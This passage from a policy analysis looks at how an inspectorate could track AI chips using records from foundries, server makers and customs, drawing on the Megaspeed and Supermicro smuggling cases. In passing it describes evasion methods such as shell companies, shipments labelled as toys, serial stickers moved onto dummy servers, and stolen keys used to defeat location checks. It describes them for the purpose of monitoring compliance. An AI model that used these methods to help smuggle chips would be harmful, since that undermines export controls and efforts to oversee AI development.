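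Export-control fines of that size are rare. When Applied Materials agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million for illegal exports to China, BIS (2026) called it the second-highest penalty it had ever imposed. Seagate paid $300 million in 2023 for shipping over $1.1 billion worth of disk drives to Huawei. In June 2026, BIS (2026) announced that Bosch will pay $36 million for sending Huawei about $72 million worth of parts. These two penalties were between a quarter and a half of the value of the goods. At the same rates, TSMC would owe roughly $140–250 million on sales of $500 million. The outcome would matter somewhat to an inspectorate, because the risk of a large fine gives foundries a reason to investigate their customers.

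TSMC knew the chip's layout, the manufacturing process, the quantity and the name on the order, but says it did not know who the real customer was. Heim argued that the design plainly showed the chip was for AI, and that TSMC should not have made it for any company headquartered in China, because the chips might be diverted to a firm like Huawei. An outside firm discovered the connection to Huawei by examining a finished Huawei product.

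The records would have misled an inspectorate less than they misled the Commerce Department, though. Sophgo is a Chinese company, so an inspector adding up China's AI chips would have counted these in the right country. Inspectors could also have asked Sophgo to account for them, since a company that buys nearly three million AI processors should be able to name some customers for them. Memory makers' records might have led inspectors to the same question. If Chinese firms made almost no HBM, most of the memory in Huawei's processors presumably came from the three foreign makers, directly or through resellers.

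The name on a chip order often differs from the eventual user for legitimate reasons. Broadcom places orders at TSMC for Google's AI chips, and Marvell does so for some of Microsoft's and Amazon's. An inspectorate that treated every such mismatch as suspicious would spend much of its time investigating legitimate orders. To identify the real user, it would need each designer to declare whom a chip was for, and some way to check the answer further down the supply chain.

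### The US rule for foundries

BIS responded to misdescribed chips with a rule that took effect in January 2025. In 2023, it had advised foundries to be suspicious of any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. BIS found that chips with fewer transistors could still exceed its performance limits. A customer could also order a chip just below the threshold and have a packaging company build it into something more powerful.

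Under the new rule, when a foundry or packaging company exports an advanced logic chip, BIS now presumes that it is a restricted data-centre chip and requires a licence. The foundry can overcome the presumption if BIS has approved the chip's designer, or if the designer qualifies for temporary "authorised" status. It can also rely on an approved packaging company to confirm the transistor count.

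To be authorised, a designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or one of a list of partner countries. It must not be located in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or have an ultimate parent headquartered there. It must also agree to give the foundry certain information, which the foundry has to report to BIS, as ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* explains. Foundries therefore already report customer information to a government. An inspectorate could ask for similar reports, though trade-secret law might not allow it.

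Under the exceptions, a Chinese designer without BIS approval could still have chips made on advanced processes if they contained fewer than 30 billion transistors, or if they had no HBM and stayed below a different limit. The House Select Committee objected that a designer could meet these conditions and still produce AI chips above the US performance limits. A chip that complied by leaving out HBM could also be among the hardest for an inspectorate to cross-check, because it would use none of the memory stacks that the inspectorate was counting.

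The move from temporary authorisation to approval has been slow. Authorised designers originally had until 13 April 2026 to apply for approval. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) extended the deadline to 31 December 2026, partly to give BIS more time to process applications. After that date a designer that has applied can remain authorised for 180 days. BIS expected the extension to add only about 20 approved designers.

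BIS tightened the rule in November 2026. BIS (2026) presented the change as a measure against Chinese companies renting American chips remotely, and its announcement did not mention foundries. But according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the text also narrows the ways foundries and packaging companies can overcome the presumption for designers that are neither approved nor authorised. The restrictions depend on where the designer is located or its ultimate parent is headquartered. They took effect on 19 November, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

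BIS sharply cut back the fast track through approved packaging companies to stop Chinese firms from ordering advanced chips through shell companies in third countries, South Korea's *Electronic Times* reported (이, 2026, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*). According to the article, the change is already affecting Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging firms. BIS had addressed a related problem in May, when it confirmed that overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies still need a licence for advanced chips wherever they operate (Crowell & Moring, 2026, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*).

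Shell companies would distort an inspectorate's figures more than Sophgo did. If a Chinese firm orders chips through a company registered in Malaysia, the foundry may count the chips correctly but record the wrong country. The inspectorate would then need company registers and bank records, as well as the foundry's books, to find out who owns the Malaysian company.

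## What do chip designers, server makers and distributors record after a sale?

Foundries and packaging plants can count AI chips, but they rarely know which data centre a chip ended up in. Chip designers such as Nvidia, server makers such as Supermicro and the distributors who resell their products record who bought the hardware, and some deal with its owner for years afterwards. Some of their records track the chip itself, while others identify only the first buyer.

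| Record | How it arises | What it follows |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number | The maker assigns one to each chip and server | The chip, but only when somebody reads it |
| Invoice | The seller bills its customer | The first buyer |
| End-user statement | The buyer states who will use the goods and where | The first buyer, and whoever that buyer chose to name |
| Warranty claim | An owner asks the maker to repair or replace a part | The chip, if its current owner goes to the maker |
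| Driver or firmware download | An operator fetches software from the maker's website | Neither reliably, since operators can copy the file |
| Fleet-monitoring software | An operator installs a program that reports on its chips | The chip, while the program is running and online |
| Installation visit | The maker's staff set up or inspect a large order | The chip, on the day of the visit |

### Paperwork and repairs

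Nvidia sells most of its data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of AI chip it makes) through distributors and other intermediaries, as Tom's Hardware points out, so its invoices usually identify those intermediaries rather than the chips' users. A server maker's invoice may identify a buyer one step closer to the user, and a distributor's perhaps two steps closer.

End-user statements are supposed to identify who will end up with the chips, but the buyer writes them, so a seller's records can be complete and still false. Hao Global, for example, agreed to buy more than 7,000 Nvidia chips from Lenovo for around $160 million. Lenovo told The Wire China that this was a standard domestic sale to an American customer, who had falsified its identity, paperwork and compliance assurances. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of smuggling by a research group that collects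 data on AI, counts 1,776 H100s from the case as having reached China, based on a plea deal.

Sellers can check what a buyer tells them against company registers and other public information. Avellar, in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, recommends software that searches these sources for hidden owners, but notes that it only screens buyers before export and cannot monitor them afterwards. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the think tank CNAS, suggests that BIS should require notice whenever a controlled chip is exported, re-exported or changes owner. Honest resales would then be recorded. A smuggler would presumably not send the notice, but the last registered owner would have to explain where the chip went.

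Warranty claims are valuable to an inspectorate because they come from whoever has the chip now. If a server sold to a Malaysian company needs a repair in Shenzhen, its maker learns that it may have been diverted. But owners of smuggled chips can avoid the maker, and a letter from Senator Cotton's office to the Commerce Secretary (2025) mentions a cottage industry in China that services them. An inspectorate could therefore learn almost nothing from the absence of claims.

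Driver downloads are even weaker evidence. The maker's website can log the internet address used to download a driver, but the address may belong to an intermediary, and an operator can install one copy on thousands of machines.

Installation visits let the maker's own staff see the hardware, but only briefly. Epoch AI quotes a press account of a broker, "William", who arranged a $120 million order of 2,400 H100s for a Chinese appliance company. The order's size triggered a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff, who wanted to ensure the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI still lists the chips among those smuggled to China.

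### Locating a chip by network delay

A chip can also help to prove where it is. Many advanced AI chips contain a secret key, a long number that should never leave the hardware, and can use it to produce a digital signature that no other chip could produce. A location check combines this signature with a stopwatch:

1. A "landmark" server at a known address sends the chip a random number and starts timing.
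2. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back.
3. The server stops timing and checks that the signature belongs to that chip.

The random number prevents the chip's owner from preparing an answer in advance. The delay then sets a maximum distance, because no signal can outrun light. In optical fibre, light covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so

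maximum distance ≈ 100 km × delay in milliseconds

Suppose a server in Singapore receives a signed reply after two milliseconds. The chip is at most 200 kilometres away, which is consistent with a data centre in southern Malaysia. It can't be in China, because even Hainan, the southernmost province, is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, and a reply from there would take about 20 milliseconds. (A radio link is faster than fibre, so a cautious inspector would allow 150 kilometres per millisecond. The conclusion would be the same.)

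Extra delay can only make a chip look farther away, so it can't help a state pass a location check that sets a maximum distance. A proxy in Singapore would have to pass the random number on to the real chip in China and wait for the signature, which adds delay. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that critics say a state could defeat location checks with proxies or artificial delays. That is a good objection to systems that try to pinpoint a chip by comparing several delays.

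A stolen key defeats the check. A computer next to the landmark server could use a copy of the key to sign at once, while the real chip could be anywhere. Each chip should have its own key, so stealing keys one at a time would be slow, but a flaw shared by every chip of one model could expose all their keys. CSIS complains that the original bill in Congress to require such checks did not specify how to verify location if the protected part of the chip were compromised.

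Missing replies are harder to interpret than false ones. A chip that replies is almost certainly near where its owner says it is, but one that doesn't reply may be smuggled, broken, unplugged or still in its box. Avellar notes that the method gives little visibility while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. CSIS adds that many data centres restrict outside connections or have none, for security, and that large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once. Inspectors could visit sites where many chips don't reply. Avellar proposes a similar sequence, with cheap delay checks first and video or on-site inspections when something looks odd.

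Cost is not much of an obstacle. CSIS estimates that the firmware update would cost under $1 million and a network of 100 to 500 landmark servers would cost $2.5–12.5 million a year. But the network does not exist yet, and an inspectorate would have to decide who runs it. Chinese regulators have already questioned Nvidia about alleged tracking features in its chips.

### What Nvidia offers and what Congress may require

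In December 2025, Nvidia announced an opt-in software service that customers install themselves to monitor a data centre's chips. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) mentions an Nvidia product of this kind called Fleet Intelligence. Optional software is useful to honest operators who want to prove where their chips are, but an operator who plans to ship them to China can choose not to install it.

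Nvidia could apparently do more to track its chips after a sale. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the Chip Security Act, says its representatives told him privately that they could meet the bill's tracking requirements, although they put nothing in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review. The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, had called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. Foster wants the bill to pass, but his account is plausible because the method needs only a digital signature and a clock.

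The Chip Security Act dates from May 2025, and a House committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. The committee's text would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips, whereas the original deadline for location checks was 180 days. The mechanism need not be inside the chip. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that Commerce could satisfy the law by choosing just one of about four options, which include location checks and periodic inspections. Rehman, who has no legal training, also objects that "periodic" does not mean unannounced, so an owner might have time to move chips before the inspectors arrive.

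The Chip Security Act is close to passing but is not yet law. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, described a July plan to attach it to the annual defence bill with two other chip bills. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to attach three chip-export bills. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. If the final text includes the act, Commerce will still have to choose a mechanism. Location checks would help an inspectorate far more than a yearly certificate would.

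### Megaspeed and the 50,000 missing chips

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that buys Nvidia hardware and rents out the computing power. Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, is the customer at many of Megaspeed's sites in Southeast Asia, according to Crypto News Navigator's summary of a Bloomberg investigation. At the time, it was generally legal to rent chips located outside China to a Chinese customer, but illegal to move restricted chips into China without a licence.

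Bloomberg compared Malaysian and Indonesian customs records of Megaspeed's chip imports with Nvidia's own count of the company's equipment. According to the customs records, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia had visited Megaspeed's sites and catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs, which left about 50,000 unexplained. Epoch AI, which quotes both counts, thinks most of the unexplained GPUs were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation and estimates their capacity at around 111,000 H100-equivalents.

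The missing hardware could have an innocent explanation. New chips often sit in storage until a building has enough power and cooling, and Senator Cotton's letter cites a report that US officials found chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre. Nvidia told Bloomberg in December 2025 that it had since checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there. The customs total could also be too high if it counted the same servers when they entered Malaysia and again when they entered Indonesia. Nvidia said it had found no evidence of diversion, and Megaspeed says it takes export controls extremely seriously.

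Some later findings make the innocent explanations harder to accept. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia did not say how many chips it had found in the warehouses. Nvidia told US officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Bloomberg also found that the count Nvidia gave officials of the chips it sold to Megaspeed through partners was 50,000 too low.

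The two shortfalls may concern the same chips. If so, Nvidia's staff may have checked Megaspeed's sites against a list that omitted 50,000 chips, and could have reported in good faith that everything was in place. An inspectorate should never let the same firm supply the list of chips and count them. In this case the better list came from customs offices, which had no stake in the result.

Nvidia had a commercial interest in Megaspeed's purchases, which Senator Cotton's letter put at nearly 2% of Nvidia's worldwide data-centre sales in 2024. This doesn't show that Nvidia falsified anything, but an inspectorate would want a party with less at stake to count the chips.

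Governments were slow to resolve the question even with legal powers. According to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026), Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected the company together with Singaporean police. The Justice Department then took over, and its criminal investigation was still open in November 2026.

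Malaysian trade records show at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips arriving for Megaspeed in November 2025, five months after the ban. Nvidia can stop its own sales quickly, but server makers and distributors may still ship hardware they already have. Nvidia still sends Megaspeed replacement parts, with Commerce's permission, and its records of those parts might give a rough idea of how many chips Megaspeed is actually running.

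Singapore began investigating Megaspeed in February 2025 over suspected false declarations about server purchases. A year later the police concluded that they had too little evidence to show that the company's former chief executive, Alice Huang, had committed an offence. The authorities cited the limited information they had received. *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police* (Koh, 2026) reports that they asked for information about Supermicro, an American firm, in 2025 and got little help. An inspectorate without police powers would probably do worse unless the supplier's home government had agreed in advance to cooperate.

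The location of the 50,000 chips had still not been publicly established in early December 2026. Commerce has since put Megaspeed and six affiliates on its list of restricted companies, according to Shilov's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* (2026). Filings also place Blackwell servers in a Shanghai data centre with ties to Megaspeed's founder, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia's newest Blackwell servers have turned up in a Shanghai data center* (2026). Serial numbers could show whether these servers contain any of the missing chips. Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to conduct what CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) calls a "comprehensive census" of its chips.

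### The dummy servers in the Supermicro case

Supermicro should have known more than Nvidia about where its servers were, since it built them, gave them serial numbers and audited the customer. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged Supermicro co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, a sales manager in Taiwan and a contractor with conspiring to divert the company's servers to China. The scheme allegedly brought in about $2.5 billion in sales from 2024 onwards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro employees accused of smuggling $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware*. Prosecutors did not charge Supermicro, and Liaw has pleaded not guilty, Fortune (2026) reported.

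According to the indictment, the servers went from the United States through Taiwan to a company in Southeast Asia, which appears not to be Megaspeed. Singh, Freifeld and Nellis reported for Reuters that workers there repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. To satisfy auditors, the defendants and their associates allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas. Before a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025, the contractor and a broker used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers and move them onto the replicas, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Gizmodo reported that surveillance cameras recorded the hair dryer being used.

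Supermicro's sales records were probably mostly accurate. They would have listed the customer, the models, the quantities and a serial number for every server. An inspectorate could have used them to calculate roughly how many AI chips had entered Southeast Asia. But the records could not show that the servers had left again, and the physical check that should have revealed this only matched stickers to a list.

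Someone might have noticed sooner by asking what the customer planned to do with so many servers. Prosecutors say the customer could not have stored or used them all. Epoch AI estimates that the shipments contained about 80,000 chips. If each chip needed as much power as Scher and Thiergart assume for an H100, together they would have drawn nearly 100 megawatts, and newer chips need more. A customer with a real data centre of that size would have an electricity contract, which a server maker could ask to see before shipping.

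A signature check would have been an even better test. An inspector who asked the machines to sign random numbers would have received no signatures, because a replica has no working chip and no key. Inspectors would have had to connect the servers to power, which takes more work than reading a label, but they could have done it for a random sample. Arriving without warning, as Rehman recommends, would also have helped, because changing thousands of labels takes time.

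The case also raises a problem for the idea that suppliers can report on their customers. Liaw was a board member and the senior vice president for business development. The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* describes messages in which the defendants allegedly discussed how to hide the scheme from Supermicro's compliance staff. If an inspectorate had asked Supermicro's sales department about this customer, the answer might have come from the people now accused of deceiving the auditors. An inspectorate would need direct contact with the compliance staff, and probably some protection for employees who contradict their managers.

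### Estimates of how much has reached China

Epoch AI's April 2026 study gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents for the total computing capacity smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's AI computing capacity and 3% of the world's. The estimate covers only chips physically in China, not those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

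Epoch AI estimated the number in two ways. The first was to count chips diverted from legitimate supply chains. Epoch AI listed the cases in indictments and press investigations, which came to roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this figure to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. The resulting median estimate was about 530,000.

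The second estimate was based on resale inside China. The researchers multiplied the number of sellers of smuggled chips by the number of chips each might sell in a year, and added an allowance for chips that buyers import without a broker. For 2024 they assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each typically selling 204 to 12,000 chips. The median resale estimate was about 700,000 chips. They combined the resale and diversion distributions by averaging random draws from each, giving diversion more weight because its cases have specific quantities. This averaging also makes the combined interval narrower than either original interval.

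The detection rate is the weakest assumption. Epoch AI assumes that about 25% of diverted capacity has been detected, with a 90% interval of 10–80% (an endnote gives 10–60%). It based the central figure partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may have little in common with chip smuggling. At that rate, the median estimate of 530,000 diverted H100-equivalents implies that about 130,000 H100-equivalents of real smuggling have been detected. For the same detected amount, the total would be 1.3 million if the true rate were 10%, and only about 165,000 if it were 80%. Epoch AI says the evidence isn't enough to choose between rates this far apart.

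Supermicro and Megaspeed account for roughly 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list of cases, and no court has ruled on either allegation. Epoch AI allows for this by letting Megaspeed's contribution fall as low as zero. The resale estimate offers some protection against an error in these two cases, but it relies on journalists' counts of sellers and follows a model by CNAS. Agreement between Epoch AI and CNAS is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if their methods were independent. CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of around 140,000.

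In September, C4ADS (2026), a Washington research organisation that works with public records, looked instead for individual shipments in trade data for 2023 to 2025. It found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, around half a percent of the sales in the Supermicro indictment. In Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026, it also found universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted chips, often as part of much larger contracts.

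C4ADS says its figures are almost certainly too low, because it counted only chips that the documents mention explicitly. According to CNAS, smugglers have labelled shipments as tea or toys, and a search for Nvidia products in customs data won't find those. The C4ADS study therefore adds very little to the estimate of the total, but it identifies routes and buyers that an inspectorate could investigate.

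With complete sales records, an inspectorate could compare the serial numbers of the chips that Nvidia and the server makers had sold with the serial numbers that each country declared. If 50,000 chips were missing from Megaspeed's sites, the discrepancy would show up even if no journalist had looked for them, so the inspectorate would not have to guess how many smugglers get caught.

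## Can production and sales records reveal a training run?

With complete supplier records, an inspectorate could estimate how much computation a country is capable of, but could not determine whether anyone there had trained a forbidden model. The number of lithography machines limits how many chips factories can make, the number made limits how many exist, and the number that exist limits how many operations anyone can perform. Each step loses information, and each limit holds only if the records are complete.

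### From machines to operations

The number of EUV machines sets only a very loose limit on how many AI chips could be made. The ten machines in the earlier example could process about 770,000 wafers a year for a chip with 20 EUV layers. If they printed only H100 processors, they would make 34 million a year at a 70% yield. That is more than all the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts at around 20 million H100-equivalents. ASML's inventory has 314 EUV machines, which at the same speed could print about a billion H100 processors a year.

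Real output is far lower, because most of these machines are used to make other kinds of chips, and memory and packaging run short before machine capacity does. An inspectorate that knew only where the machines were would learn very little about a country with many of them, though it would learn more about a country with few.

Records of wafers, memory stacks and finished packages give a much tighter limit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* is a public attempt at this kind of comparison for 2024 and 2025. It uses estimated chip sales to calculate the wafers, memory and packaging needed, then compares the result with estimated supply. It has to adjust for manufacturing delays, unsold stock, and chips that designers wrote off when export controls blocked their sale. The written-off chips would appear in a foundry's production records but not in the designer's sales records.

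Production records can't show whether a prohibited training run took place. Their totals include chips that have since failed, and a working chip may be training a model, running one for users or switched off. At 40% of their rated speed, 20 million H100s could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁹ operations in a year, 250,000 times the amount that Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would prohibit in a single run.

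### Balancing the account

An inspectorate could check a country's chips in the way an auditor checks a warehouse:

chips unaccounted for = opening stock + production + imports − exports − retirements − declared holdings

Suppose a country starts the year with 400,000 chips, makes 100,000, imports 150,000, exports 30,000 and scraps 20,000. It should end the year with 600,000. If it declares 560,000, then 40,000 are unaccounted for. But if the inspectorate knows the opening stock only to within 10%, the true gap could be anywhere from zero to 80,000.

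Suppliers and customs offices can provide the figures for production and trade. The figures for retired chips and declared holdings come from the country itself, so it could falsify those most easily. Opening stock is the hardest to establish, because nobody was tracking most of these chips when they were sold. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if inspectors tracked every new chip, they would need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began. That seems right, but any chips they missed could keep running for years.

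Trade figures can also conflict. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At around $31,000 a chip, the difference would buy about 100,000 H100s, though part of a server's price is for other components. Some of the difference could be innocent. Customs offices often record imports by country of origin, so when a Malaysian server is sent through Hong Kong, Malaysia can record an export to Hong Kong while China records an import from Malaysia. An inspectorate's conclusion would depend on which country's figure it used.

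Hong Kong may also hold many chips in transit. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were stored there, waiting for Beijing to approve their import. Nvidia might have recorded them as sold even though no mainland data centre had received them.

### The global count

Koopmanschap and Barten give a total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Of these, 15.7 million can be traced to an owning company, 1.12 million are attributed to China, and 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners.

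The figures come from Epoch AI's ownership data and are in H100-equivalents, not physical chips. Google's TPUv7 chip counts as about 2.3 H100s, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's chips in one quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100s. An inspectorate would need a count of physical chips to match them with serial numbers, and a count in H100-equivalents to judge how much a gap matters.

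The accounting identity simplifies for the whole world. Imports and exports cancel out, apart from goods in transit. Epoch AI's sales data start in 2022, so the opening stock is close to zero, and it doesn't subtract retirements. No country has declared its holdings to an inspectorate, so the 15.7 million must stand in for them:

20.2 million − 15.7 million = 4.5 million

Subtracting the Chinese chips leaves about 3.4 million. These are in the "other" category because they remain after Epoch AI has estimated the largest buyers' shares, not because they are hidden. Their owners include CoreWeave, a cloud company with 850 megawatts of active data-centre capacity. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents on 1.9 gigawatts, so at the same ratio CoreWeave would have around 760,000, nearly a quarter of the category. The rest includes smaller cloud companies, national laboratories and government-backed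 projects. Epoch AI says the government-backed projects made up about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. Nvidia and its distributors could presumably name many of these buyers from their invoices.

Epoch AI "traced" chips to Microsoft and Meta by estimating their purchases, not by following individual chips. It took Nvidia's statements about how much revenue came from its largest customers, divided that revenue using analysts' estimates, and checked the result against the companies' capital spending. A chip diverted after its first sale could still be in the first buyer's total. Researchers have located only 15% of the 20.2 million at known sites, partly because they looked only for large sites.

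Smuggled chips, for example, are probably included in the 20.2 million because a legitimate seller usually sold them first, but the 1.12 million for China leaves them out. Adding Epoch AI's median smuggling estimate would bring China to about 1.8 million. Epoch AI's newer customs-based data put about 10% of the world's AI computing power in China, while its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gave Chinese companies just over 5%. The two figures measure different things over different periods, and smuggling accounts for some of the difference.

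Koopmanschap and Barten expect that a large share of the 4.5 million chips could be traced with more work, leaving "on the order of a million" untraced. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. But the figure is a guess about how many chips could be traced, and it assumes that nobody has hidden chips already attributed to a known owner. The bound could also be too high, because a million chips scattered among hundreds of small firms could not be used as a single cluster.

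Ordinary delays can produce discrepancies just as large. Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were operating by then. Inspectors who compared sales with chips in operation would have found a gap of 4 to 8 million H100-equivalents, even if every owner had been honest.

The total stock of AI chips is uncertain. Most of the estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5, and it does not track every chipmaker. The chipmakers' own records would greatly reduce this error, but even a 1% error would be 200,000 H100-equivalents. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the capacity added each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, which would imply a stock of 50–60 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. A 1% error would then be more than half a million.

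### From chips to a training run

The number of operations in a training run is

operations = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers. Take 30,000 H100s running for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) at 40% utilisation:

30,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 9 × 10²⁵ operations

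The answer also depends on whether the developer trained with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100 a peak of 1,979 trillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers, twice the 16-bit rate. A developer that used 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation could therefore perform nearly 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and no supplier's records would show which format it used.

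A training run of 9 × 10²⁵ operations is probably modest by late 2026. GPT-4, released in 2023, took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI found that the largest runs were growing four- to fivefold a year, but it has little data on closed models since early 2025. If the growth continued, the largest runs now take several times 10²⁷ operations. The hardware is also unexceptional, since Epoch AI lists a single data centre with 300,000 H100-equivalents as early as June 2025.

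The same run looks very different when compared with the limits in proposed agreements. Koopmanschap and Barten compare Scher and colleagues' draft with three other 2025 proposals: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The table shows how many H100s it would take to reach each limit in 90 days at 40% utilisation.

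| Operations in one run | What the proposals would do above this level | H100s needed | Share of 20.2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Scher and colleagues: require approval and monitoring | 4 | 0.00002% |
| 10²⁴ | Scher and colleagues: prohibit | 320 | 0.002% |
| 10²⁵ | Al Ramiah and colleagues: prohibit; Miotti and colleagues, Aguirre: regulate | 3,200 | 0.02% |
| 10²⁷ | Miotti and colleagues, Aguirre: prohibit | 320,000 | 1.6% |

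The run with 30,000 H100s would be ninety times Scher and colleagues' limit, but less than a tenth of the amount Miotti and colleagues or Aguirre would prohibit. With good supplier records, an inspectorate might notice 320,000 missing H100s by subtracting one global total from another, but it has no realistic chance of noticing 320 that way. It could still find them by tracking individual serial numbers, and Koopmanschap and Barten argue that tracking each new chip should keep working when the limit is low.

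Two of the proposals also limit processing speed, which is closer to what suppliers can measure. Miotti and colleagues would prohibit clusters capable of more than 10¹⁹ operations a second, or about 10,000 H100s at full speed, and Aguirre would set the limit at 10²⁰. Inspectors could check such a limit by counting the chips in a cluster, without knowing what the chips were computing. The 30,000 H100s would exceed the lower limit even if they were idle.

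Small gaps in production and sales records become more dangerous as training requires less computing. Suppose better algorithms and data cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. After three years, a model that once needed 30,000 H100s for 90 days would need about 1,100, or fewer than 500 of Google's TPUv7 chips. Even a discrepancy of 2,000 chips would then be too large for an inspectorate that could tolerate 20,000 at the start. Scher and colleagues would restrict some AI research partly for this reason.

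Satellites also become less useful as sites get smaller. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents usually has large water-cooled chiller plants, which are unusual for a building of its size. A site with 1,000 can use air-cooled equipment like that on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. They cite a satellite-image classifier that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones.

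### Computing that supplier records miss

A developer can train a model without buying any chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, probably the most of any AI developer. Supplier records would list nearly all of that hardware under cloud companies such as Microsoft and Oracle.

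The same is true of foreign customers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were available to rent commercially. A run on 30,000 H100s would need 0.3% of those 9 million. The customer could finish in 90 days and take the trained model home as a file, without any chips crossing a border. BIS aimed its November rule at Chinese companies that rent chips this way. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls for something like a know-your-customer scheme, which would require cloud companies to establish who their clients are. An inspectorate would need the cloud companies' customer records as well as the chipmakers' records.

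Splitting a training run over many sites is less of a problem for production and sales records than for satellites, because 30,000 missing chips are still missing if they are in 30 buildings. But an agreement that exempts small clusters creates a loophole. Under the draft agreement, owners would not have to register clusters of 16 H100-equivalents or fewer, so 2,000 clusters of 15 could contain 30,000 unregistered chips. Linking so many tiny clusters for training would be very inefficient today, but inspectors would still have to expect some unregistered chips in every country and decide how many to tolerate. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave consumer graphics cards out of their analysis, though they warn that future training might use them.

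A developer can also switch chips from one job to another. In 2025, about half of OpenAI's computing power went to research and training, and the other half to serving users. Moving 30,000 H100-equivalents from serving users to training would take about 3.5% of the half that served users. The chips would stay in the same racks with the same owner, so suppliers' production and sales records would not show the switch.

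### Checks at the data centre

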